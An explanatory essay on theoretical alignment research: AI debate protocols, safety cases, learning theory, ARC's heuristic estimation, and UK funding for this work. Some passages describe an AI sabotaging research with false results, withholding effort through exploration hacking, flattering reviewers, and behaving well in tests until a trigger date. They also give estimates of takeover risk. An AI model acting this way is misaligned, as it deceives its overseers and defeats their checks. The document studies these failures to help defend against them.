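When debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can win by making its mistake too hard to locate. Suppose it offers an argument with 100 steps, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is wrong, but it can only pick a step at random, so it will catch the flaw 1% of the time. If the debate has five levels and the honest debater has to guess among four subclaims at each, its chance of finding the flaw is one in 1,024.

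Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it arose in experiments with human debaters. In her arithmetic example, a dishonest debater claims that the product of two very large primes is itself prime. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the claim is false. The dishonest debater then divides all the smaller numbers into 100 ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. To refute this, the opponent would have to find a factor, and much of modern cryptography depends on nobody being able to do that quickly.

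The judge cannot solve the problem by siding with whoever doubts the argument, because a true argument with 100 difficult steps looks the same to the judge as a flawed one. Rewarding doubt would also teach the second debater to reject sound arguments.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided obfuscation by requiring the first debater to write out its whole argument in steps simple enough for a person to judge. The second debater points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge can also question separate copies of each debater, which makes it harder for either to keep up a false story.

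For a task of T steps, each honest debater does work proportional to T log T, only a little more than the task itself requires. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T becomes.

People disagree, so another version of the protocol treats their judgements as probabilities. Suppose an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because its method is flawed. It must state what share of people would agree with that decision, say 75%. If the second AI objects, the judge polls people and compares the result with 75%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the correct side wins at least three times in five, and repeating the protocol can make the correct result nearly certain. The proof requires that small errors do not build up. If every human probability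 shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K times δ.

The number of people to poll depends on K but not on the length of the task, though it can still be too large to be practical. With the constants printed in the paper, K = 1 already requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Constants in proofs like this are usually much larger than necessary, so this figure is a poor guide to how many answers a practical version would need.

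The larger limitation is that doubly-efficient debate requires a complete written argument. A programmer who worked this way would have to document every line so fully that the documentation already answered any question a reviewer could raise. The original form of debate was attractive because nobody had to write out the other 1,023 branches. Doubly-efficient debate also assumes that such a human-readable argument exists and that both debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step.

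### Debating with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to following a single branch but changes the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The second, the estimator, only has to say how probable each subclaim is, much as a reviewer who cannot find the bug in a program can often say how likely each part is to contain one. The prover then picks the estimate that seems most mistaken and says whether it is too high or too low. It breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the estimator gives new probabilities. These steps repeat until a person judges the last claim.

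The prover's payoff works like a bet. Suppose the estimator gives the final claim a 70% chance of being true, and the prover says this is too low. The prover gains 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 if the judge finds the claim true and loses 0.7 otherwise. If 70% of such claims are true, the prover's average gain is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. In earlier rounds, the prover bets similarly on whether the estimator's new probabilities will agree with its old ones. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. As in logical induction, a bettor can profit only from probabilities that are wrong in a way it can detect.

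This removes the advantage of an obfuscated argument, because the estimator no longer has to find the flaw. When one of 100 steps is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give the conclusion a 0% chance of being true and each step a 99% chance. If the prover picks a step and bets that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 if the step is one of the 99 true ones and loses 0.99 if it is the false one, so it breaks even on average.

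But the estimator could give the same probabilities when all 100 steps are true. An honest prover would then gain only 0.01 from each bet, although the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion. To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The chain of 100 steps has ρ = 100, because if each step is wrong 1% of the time, the errors can be arranged so that some step is always wrong. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most of 99 published studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 studies supported the drug, one error would be enough, and ρ would be 50.

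The main theorem has two parts, where d is the number of rounds in which the prover breaks a claim down. A prover that can answer every subclaim it raises, and argues in a stable way, can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the average payoff below

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η,

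where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator grows. Wrong answers therefore earn less. If both players are close to an equilibrium, with the estimator responding as well as it can to the prover, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. For ε = 1%, that is 95%. Developers could also detect failure, because the prover's average payoff would drop below a known level.

If a true answer has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe way to fail, but it could exclude a lot of useful work. One wrong line invalidates a mathematical proof, so they suggest sending mathematical claims to a proof-checking program and keeping debate for subjects where many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion.

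The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed it, and the definition above comes from the corrected version of July 2026. Irving and his co-authors had checked the main theorem about uncertain judgements in the 2023 paper with Lean, a program that checks proofs. The later theorem's published proof gives less assurance than a machine-checked one would, as the error showed.

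### Gaps between the theorem and a working method

AISI acknowledges that every known debate protocol is insufficient in some way. One problem it lists is that nobody knows how to find the estimator whose existence the theorem guarantees. The proof starts with an estimator's guesses, looks for a test by which the prover could tell them from the truth, corrects them and repeats. Few corrections are needed, so the resulting estimator is fairly small. But each correction requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. AISI suspects that exponential time is unavoidable in general, and asks researchers to prove this or find natural assumptions that avoid it. Ordinary training might still find a good estimator, since neural networks often learn things that no theorem guarantees they will learn, but then the guarantee would depend on an experiment.

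The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The bound on its size includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion billion for 20. The bound also grows with 1/η². With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096, and the margin needed for 95% accuracy makes 1/η² about 170 billion. These are upper limits, and a trained estimator might need far less. Still, "comparable effort" here means that the estimator's computing needs grow at a manageable rate when q, d and ρ stay fixed, which is a weaker claim than that a developer could afford to run it.

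Another concern is that an AI could offer many pieces of evidence that seem independent but come from one source. If each of the 66 favourable studies has a separate 10% chance of being wrong, the majority changes in about one case in 5,000. If they all use one dataset that has a 10% chance of being faulty, the majority changes in one case in ten. The corrected definition of stability covers both cases because it allows errors to occur together in any pattern. It assumes the worst pattern, which here limits the chance of a change to 39%. A judge who wants a tighter limit has to know which studies share a source.

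The theorem also treats human judgement as the standard of truth. A majority vote can correct most random mistakes. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each judge right only 40% of the time on some kinds of question, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding judges makes it worse. Debaters trained to win would learn to steer disputes towards those questions. AISI asks whether an estimator could be allowed to block such questions, but nobody has yet shown how it would recognise them.

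A judge may reach the correct verdict and still be misled. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can establish a true claim while framing the evidence to influence how people interpret it. For example, a debater could describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or as killing one patient in ten, and a protocol that checks only whether claims are true would accept either. AISI has a related worry that when a task has many acceptable answers, an AI could always choose the one that serves some other purpose.

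Finally, a debater may withhold its best answer. Training reinforces only the behaviour a system tries, so a system could preserve an unwanted habit by never trying the strategy that would replace it, which is called exploration hacking. A theorem about equilibrium does not cover this case, because training that stalls this way has not reached the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the prover and training the estimator further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, they would take that as evidence that it had not been holding back. They consider the lack of a reliable solution to exploration hacking a major gap.

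### Newer protocols and their limits

Some of these gaps have already narrowed. The three researchers who corrected the theorem worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The first debater marks each subclaim true or false. The second calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to those marks, and the first loses immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

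In the example of the 99 studies, if the first debater marks 66 as favourable and the majority claim is false, at least 17 of those marks are wrong. Choosing one of the 66 at random finds a false one about a quarter of the time. Over five levels, a debate has at least a 1 in 4⁵ (1,024) chance of catching a lie, and about 4,700 debates would give a 99% chance of catching it. Checking the whole tree would mean judging 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion.

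The second debater does not need to know which subclaims are true, so developers no longer need an estimator that only an exponential-time method could find. Honesty is also the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does, while the earlier theorem held only on average. But the protocol still needs stable arguments. Li and colleagues explained this requirement by proving that any method that can only ask people for judgements, without knowing how they reach them, needs a number of questions that grows at least as fast as ρ^d. AISI wanted impossibility results of this kind, and this one implies that a better protocol must use some knowledge of how people make judgements. The paper credits Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and the US National Science Foundation with supporting two of its authors, but does not credit the Alignment Project.

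*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects to using two debaters, because debate assumes that they are equally able and that one is truthful. Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that a single powerful prover can convince a weak checker of any true answer to a problem in PSPACE. But that method requires exact instructions for the whole computation, and nobody has those for human judgement. AISI's alignment team has claimed that "to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize", meaning that it must still work when part of the computation is a black box that one can only query. Other researchers have proved that no single-prover method does this for every computation.

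Chen and colleagues found methods for checking computations whose results do not depend on just a few human judgements. Suppose an AI's conclusion would stand unless more than 1% of the judgements behind it were wrong. If the conclusion is false, more than 1% of the judgements the AI reported must be wrong, and checking 300 at random will find a wrong one about 95% of the time. Later questions may depend on earlier judgements, so a dishonest AI could change its reports as the checks proceed. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the AI commit beforehand to a short summary of all the judgements. Their condition closely resembles stability, so the evidence still needs some redundancy without a second debater.

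AISI also funds work on prover-verifier games, in which a powerful, untrusted AI tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier. The colour-blind woman with two balls and her friend play a simple game of this kind. In the machine-learning version, the verifier can learn from the exchange. AISI asks how to train the prover, which problems allow guarantees, and whether the games provably fail on problems that matter in practice. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the Alignment Project's advisers, helped develop self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove it to a verifier. As Chen and colleagues point out, that work covers computations for which interactive proofs already exist, so it offers little help with tasks such as legal advice.

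### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case gives reasons and evidence that a system will do no serious harm where people plan to use it. Buhl and colleagues wrote theirs for a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works for about 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the AI sabotages research by producing false results.

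The safety argument rests on four claims: training has taught the AI to play the debate game well, good play means that its answers are mostly correct, its answers will stay mostly correct during use, and the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. The argument needs two proofs. One must show that debaters with realistic computing power could reach the game's equilibrium, and the other that a debate along one branch gives nearly the same result as an exhaustive debate in which people judge every branch.

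That second proof would not show that the exhaustive debate finds the truth. A debater might define a word differently from one subclaim to the next, and a judge who sees only the last step would not notice. Some truths may also rest on experience that nobody can turn into a chain of arguments, such as a scientist's sense of which project will work. Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates to measure how well people judge. They would also test whether the AI that stands in for human judges during training can plan and deceive well enough to misrepresent those judges on purpose. They list no evidence for the claim that real questions allow stable arguments.

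Their third claim relies on continued training. While the AI is in use, the company would put its answers and actions through debate and retrain it on the results. This can correct a gradual change in behaviour, but only if no single mistake made before the next round of training is disastrous.

The fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions between resets with an error rate of 1%, and effective sabotage requires 50 bad actions. It will make ten errors on average, and if the errors are independent, it will almost never make 50. But an AI that made 50 errors in one run out of five and none in the others would have the same average. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that the remaining errors are as harmful as possible, and rely on the data centre's isolation to limit the damage. They say that the argument "is not strong with current techniques",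 and that it fails for settings where a few mistakes could cause a catastrophe.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers mostly try to justify a system after building it, whereas engineers in older safety-critical industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism seems only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, whose safety case specifies the training method, the continued training and the resets. But their paper concerns one imagined system, and no developer has yet had to maintain such an argument while the system changed.

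### What experiments have found

Earlier experiments gave debate modest support. A review by Buhl and colleagues found that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as the full text of a story, but not in tests where the debaters had little or no such advantage. Most studies used the same reading-comprehension dataset and short debates with few levels, so they hardly tested the recursive structure the theorems describe.

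A judge's accuracy after a debate can also be misleading, because judges who are right 70% of the time may have been just as accurate before it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore accounts for what judges believed beforehand, which separates the effect of the debate from answers that people already knew or that were in an AI judge's training data. The human judges improved, but the weaker AI judges did not. Judges who were very confident after the debate were more reliable, and those who began less confident gained more.

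This matters for the safety case because Buhl and colleagues plan to train with an AI that simulates human judgements, which are expensive to collect. If weaker AI judges do not benefit from debate as people do, good results with human judges will not show that the simulated judge is adequate. However, the judge's task is easier in the theorems than in most experiments, since the judge rules on one small claim at the end instead of weighing a whole exchange. An experiment that followed the protocols more closely might give a different result.

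Debate-like training has worked at scale in mathematics. Li and colleagues point to DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system trained with one model that criticises a proof and another that criticises the criticism. Mathematics suits this training because each step of a proof is either valid or not. It is less clear that it would work in the social sciences, which Li and colleagues give as an example of a field that requires human judgement.

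The theorems and experiments also leave a gap between the strategy that wins a debate and the one a trained system learns. Theorists usually suppose that people's true preferences are a function that an AI can compute and people cannot, then prove that an honest debater can win. A developer, however, has to produce that honest debater by training on a limited number of examples. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should therefore be central to research on scalable oversight.

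## The case for a mathematical theory of learning and agents

Both British programmes have also funded research on learning itself. ARIA funded Vanessa Kosoy, one of the inventors of infra-Bayesianism, to study learners that cannot fully describe the world they act in. The Alignment Project made learning theory one of its research areas. It also supports the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that wants to estimate how often a neural network will fail without first observing a failure. This work is closer to the older theory of idealised agents than anything else the two programmes fund.

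### When the truth is not on the list

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims for a theory that researchers could use to prove that an alignment method works under clear assumptions, Kosoy writes in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*. The obvious starting point is Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner begins with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability and revises the probabilities as evidence arrives. The usual guarantees assume that one hypothesis on the list is true, an assumption learning theorists call realizability.

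Suppose a learner believes that a coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time. If one of these is right, a few dozen tosses will almost certainly show which. But suppose the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. After 54 heads and 46 tails, the learner's odds for that hypothesis are 9⁸ to one, or about 43 million to one. More tosses don't help, because the difference between the number of heads and tails keeps drifting above and below zero, so the learner swings between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

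Adding a fair coin to the list would fix this example, but no list is long enough for an AI that acts in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the world would require far more computation than the agent has. The problem is worse when the world contains other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, and each assumes that the other repeats some fixed pattern. Both are wrong, because each is trying to find the other's pattern instead of repeating one. Game theorists have looked for a natural set of strategies that includes the best way of learning about that set. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe this as an open problem in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*.

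Another approach, agnostic learning, assumes nothing about the world and requires only that the learner do nearly as well as the best strategy on a fixed list. Kosoy and Pathak report that this often takes an impractical amount of computation when the learner only has to make predictions. When the learner's actions affect what happens next, agnostic learning usually takes an impractical amount of data as well.

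### Guarantees from sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis be true while describing only part of the world. For each action, the hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the learner assumes that an opponent may choose any member of the set. The set must be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it. A household robot's hypothesis might give exact probabilities for how a cup slides across a table but only a range of probabilities for what the people in the room will do.

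Suppose a robot courier chooses between two roads each day. Under the true hypothesis, it arrives on time with probability 0.7 by the side road, and with a probability anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9 by the main road, depending on other drivers. The opponent can pick a different value within that range every day, taking account of everything the courier has done so far. The main road guarantees only 0.6, so the best guaranteed value, V*, is 0.7. The courier doesn't know these figures at first, and its regret over T days measures what this ignorance costs:

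regret = T × V* − expected number of deliveries on time.

The benchmark over 1,000 days is 700 deliveries, so a courier that expects to make 680 has a regret of 20. If the main road happens to be good and the courier makes 850 deliveries by using it, its regret is −150.

Real drivers are not conspiring against the courier, and the courier need not always plan as if they were, because more than one hypothesis can be true. If the main road always stays between 0.8 and 0.9, then a narrower hypothesis with that range is also true, and it guarantees 0.8. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret against every hypothesis on its list must do about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. The learner therefore prepares for the worst only where it has found no reliable pattern.

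Under the best bounds, regret grows no faster than roughly √T, where T is the number of rounds. Leaving out constants, that is 100 over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million, so the average regret per round falls from 1% to 0.1%. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduced this way of measuring regret for problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one option and sees the outcome. Appel and Kosoy extended it to tasks with many steps, where the previous bound had grown as T^(2/3). Part of their algorithm imitates a prediction market, much as a logical inductor does.

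*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives a related result for learners that only make predictions. The learner may give several answers at once, such as "rain or snow", and the prediction counts as correct if one of the answers is right and the true hypothesis excludes none of them. Up to logarithmic factors, the lowest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee over N predictions is constant, proportional to √N, or equal to N. For a million predictions, the second case means about 1,000 mistakes and the third gives no useful guarantee. The Alignment Project asks whether the mathematics behind this division could predict how well deep networks handle unfamiliar inputs or attempts to bypass their safeguards.

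### What a learner can afford to compute

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm learns from few examples but may take far too long to run. In 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a special case in which the options and the outcomes each form a ball and the unknown constraints between them are linear. The algorithm keeps a set of average outcomes it treats as possible, in the shape of a stretched ball. This set starts small, so the algorithm begins with an optimistic estimate of how bad outcomes can be. It picks the option whose worst outcome in the set is best. If the average result then falls outside the set, the algorithm enlarges the set to include it.

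The learner loses some reward with each surprise, but the number of surprises grows only logarithmically with time. When there is no surprise, the learner receives roughly the reward it expected, which is at least the benchmark minus a small error. In the first version of the algorithm, the learner tries an option for n rounds before it reconsiders. Over T rounds, it loses about n in total to surprises and about T/√n to noise in the other rounds. With T = 1,000,000 and n = 10,000, each loss is about 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The second version ends a trial as soon as the evidence against the record is strong enough, which reduces each loss to about 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit the language model GPT-6 Astra with this improvement, which it found from their notes.

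The same paper contains the most serious objection to the approach. If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. A simplex is the shape made by all the possible probabilities of a finite list of outcomes, such as a triangle for three outcomes, so the problem is intractable even in a very natural case. The problem is also hard if the set of options has flat sides, as it can when several budgets limit what the learner may choose. In most of these cases, even a learner that already knew the true hypothesis would have no fast way to find the best option. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best option is easy but learning is hard.

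A hardness result shows that no method is fast on every problem in a family, but the problems an AI meets may be easier. Kosoy and Pathak reasonably hope to find more kinds of structure that allow fast learning. So far, though, the guarantee applies only to a narrow class of problems, and it isn't obvious that this class includes those a robot would face in a kitchen.

Low regret also does not rule out a disaster. A courier that loses one day in a thousand has low regret, even if it drove into a river on one of those days. The theory behind these bounds assumes that the learner can try again, either in the next round or after the task restarts. In *Learning Theory*, the part of the Alignment Project's agenda on this subject, UK AISI asks for an algorithm that still has low regret when some mistakes are irreversible and the true world is outside the list of hypotheses. UK AISI says it knows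 of no earlier work on that question.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists Kosoy's grant, which she held through the organisation ALTER, as closed. The research continues on a small scale. The 2026 paper credits support from ARIA and Coefficient Giving, but an appeal to fund a third researcher at Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, raised nothing.

### Which solution training selects

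Kosoy and her colleagues design a learner and then prove something about it. Developers of neural networks have a different problem, because a great many settings of a network's numbers fit the training data about equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, predicts which of these solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. It gives each solution a score called its free energy, and the lowest score wins:

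F = nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss (how badly the solution fits each example), and λ is the learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the network's parameters must be set for the solution to work. Suppose the loss rises with the square of a parameter's distance from its best value. After n examples, the data can barely distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than 1/n, so the parameter can move by about 1/√n. If ten parameters behave like this, the volume of good settings is proportional to n^(−5), which gives λ = 5. If only four do, λ = 2. Parameters that can change without affecting the loss add nothing to λ. Neural networks have many such parameters, so λ can be far smaller than the parameter count would suggest.

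For example, solution A might have λ = 2, while solution B has λ = 5 and a loss lower by 0.00001 per example. At a million examples, B's better fit improves its score by 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 nats, the unit for scores that use natural logarithms. Its higher λ worsens the score by 3 × log 1,000,000, or about 41 nats, so A is favoured. At ten million examples, the better fit improves B's score by 100 nats and the higher λ worsens it by about 48, so B is favoured.

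The change is sudden because each nat of difference between the scores multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The two scores are equal at about 4.6 million examples. At four million, the odds favour A by about 270 to one, and at five million they favour B by about 40 to one. This may explain why a network's behaviour sometimes changes abruptly.

The example also shows how training could favour an unwanted rule that the data contradict. Suppose A is the rule "write what the reviewer likes" and B is the rule "write what is true, even when the reviewer dislikes it". The two differ on one training example in 100,000, where B fits better by one nat. A million examples contain ten such cases, too few to outweigh the greater precision B requires, but ten million contain a hundred, which is enough. If the two rules never differed in training, training would favour the one with the lower λ, safe or not,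 however much data there was.

UK AISI invites research on whether measurements of λ during training can predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty. Researchers can estimate λ for a trained network by letting its parameters drift at random near their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises. In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked these estimates while training a two-layer language model with about three million parameters, and found that the estimates marked distinct stages of learning. The largest models are many thousands of times bigger, and forecasting that one will start to deceive people is much harder than recognising stages of learning in a small model.

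The main theoretical objection is that the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner that weighs every possible setting, whereas gradient descent follows a single path and may never reach the favoured solution. The best available reply is to measure λ, which may still be a useful indicator of change even if training is only roughly Bayesian. But λ is a single number, and an honest solution and a dishonest one can have the same λ. UK AISI therefore also invites work on susceptibilities, which measure how a trained model responds to small changes in its data. It asks whether susceptibilities could show how to change the training data to produce a particular change in behaviour.

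### Estimates in place of proofs

ARC tries to predict what a network will do from the network itself. A proof would be ideal, but proving that no input makes a network fail may require accounting for every input. Complexity theorists doubt that claims of this form always have short proofs, even for ordinary circuits. AISI expects many arguments about rare failures to be estimates rather than proofs, and wants them in a form that a machine can check even if no person can follow them.

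Mathematicians already reason this way about prime numbers. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. About 1 in every log x numbers near x is prime. If the two numbers in a pair were prime independently of each other, there would be about 6,250 pairs of twin primes below a million. But they are not independent, because if one is odd, so is the other. Correcting for this, and for similar effects of dividing by 3, 5 and larger primes, raises the estimate to about 8,250. That is within 1% of the true count, 8,169, even though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. It gives the best estimate based on the structure noticed so far, and the estimate changes when someone points out more.

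Heuristic arguments, unlike sampling, do not assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of estimating what share of the whole numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 do. A sampler would estimate 52%. ARC's method starts from 50%, since there is no known reason for an even or an odd count to be more common, and corrects only for the 1,000 numbers checked, which gives 50.000002%.

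That rule matters for AI models that behave well only during tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A million tests in 2026 may never trigger the failure, which becomes common in 2032. If developers could estimate the chance of such a failure from the model's internal workings, they could also train the model to make the failure less likely without ever having seen it.

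ARC's clearest result so far, which the Alignment Project helped to fund, concerns simple networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. For example, suppose a single artificial neuron passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If its input follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average to within 1% by sampling would typically take about 21,000 samples.

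Later layers are harder because each neuron receives many correlated values whose combined distribution is only roughly a bell curve. Wu and colleagues track the averages, then the variances and correlations, then further quantities called cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. They prove that for a network of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, the best version of the method reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling if the layers are wide enough. The proof covers a particular class of neurons, but experiments gave similar results for the commonly used kind.

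In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the method was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The theory helped Wu and colleagues design the method as well as justify it. When they removed two corrections suggested by their error analysis, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

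The results were most striking for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated the probability of events that happen about once in 570,000 trials, with a typical error of less than 30%. Drawing that many samples would produce such an event only about 1% of the time, and the estimate would otherwise be zero.

But a network with random weights has not learned anything, and training gives the weights structure that the method assumes is absent. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, this worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly for this reason. The inputs were also random numbers from a known distribution, whereas nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of text that people send to a chatbot.

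### Coincidences and their explanations

To move from random networks to trained ones, ARC needs to know that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. Its computational no-coincidence conjecture, which Eric Neyman proposed, makes this idea precise for circuits, and AISI invites applicants to prove it. For example, a circuit might turn 30 bits into 30 bits and give a different output for every input. About a million of its inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled these at random, about one in 1,024 would give an output that also ends in ten zeros, or about 1,000 in total, and it would be an outrageous coincidence if there were none.

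According to the conjecture, every such circuit has a reason for the coincidence, in the form of a short piece of advice that lets a fast program distinguish the circuit from nearly all random ones. The advice is weaker than a proof, because the program may also accept a few circuits that lack the property. By analogy, if a trained network behaves in a way that seems extremely unlikely, some structure should explain the behavior, and ARC could add that structure to its estimate.

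However, the conjecture would guarantee only that the advice exists, not that anyone could find it. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody who reads it can learn anything beyond what it does. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in the same way, inspecting the finished network would not reveal it in the worst case. ARC aims to avoid this by watching all of training and recording each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can conceal it. This seems a sensible way around the problem, but ARC has yet to show that it works. Its researcher writes that they do not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

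Other parts of the plan are at an even earlier stage. ARC has spent little time on real-world data or on which behaviour to reward. It also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated a precise conjecture about how to do this.

Paul Christiano, now ARC's executive director, describes its programme in *Returning to ARC* (2026) as two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be right, is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. If the second bet is right, a search like the one that trains a network could also find the explanations. A reader of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique of the plan, defended this idea by pointing out that similar objections could once have been made to gradient descent,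 which might have seemed unable to learn when to memorise facts and when to compress them into a theory. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because gradient descent has a loss to reduce and ARC has not yet found an equivalent score for explanations.

Christiano puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. He is recruiting staff, including someone to automate more of the research. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

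## How much money went to theory, and how that compares with experimental work

The two British programmes, ARIA's Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project, have headline budgets of £59m and £27m, or £86m in total. Both budgets cover software, applications or experiments as well as mathematics, and some of the money may be counted twice because ARIA helps to fund the Alignment Project. Research that mainly produces definitions and theorems probably received around £15m to £18m. If theory also includes building tools that check proofs and applying statistics to language models, the figure could be as high as £61m.

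### The mathematics in ARIA's £59m

The first call for proposals from Dalrymple's programme at ARIA was for theory. It offered up to £3.5m in total for the first year of TA1.1, the work on mathematical languages for world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards, which would average about £220,000 to £350,000. Its project list for this area now has 22 entries, which would average about £160,000 if they had shared the original £3.5m, though ARIA may have added money since.

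The £3.5m is 6% of the programme's budget, but it covers only one year. The theorists' full specification document was due in September 2026, about two years after their work began. If the second year cost as much as the first, the theory projects received about £7m, or 12% of the budget.

ARIA planned to spend far more on machine learning than on theory. In June 2025, Dalrymple's programme invited bids for a single £18m grant to run the original TA2 from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. The winner also had to raise at least £3.6m from other sources. For-profit companies and universities could not host the work directly, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards. In effect, ARIA wanted to fund a new non-profit AI laboratory. It later cancelled this part of the programme, so the £18m reflects its original plan rather than its actual spending on machine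 learning. The planned grant was about five times the amount offered to theorists in their first year.

Subtracting both sums from £59m leaves £37.5m. The timetable in the June 2025 call suggests that much of this money, and most of the programme, was for building things with the mathematics once the theorists had finished it. Teams in TA1.2 and TA1.3 would turn the theorists' document into working software by September 2027. Teams in the original TA3 would narrow their work to between two and four areas of application in July 2026, then deliver products or pilots by the end of 2027.

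A broader definition of theory would include everything except the original TA2, which comes to £41m. The case for it is that a program that checks proofs is a tool of formal verification, and a certified grid controller would be a mathematical achievement as well as a product. But this definition counts the cost of applying theory as spending on theory, much like counting the cost of building a bridge as spending on mechanics.

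### How the Alignment Project reached £27m

UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15m when it launched on 30 July 2025. Its initial partners were the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced £12m of new money and six new partners: OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, and Renaissance Philanthropy.

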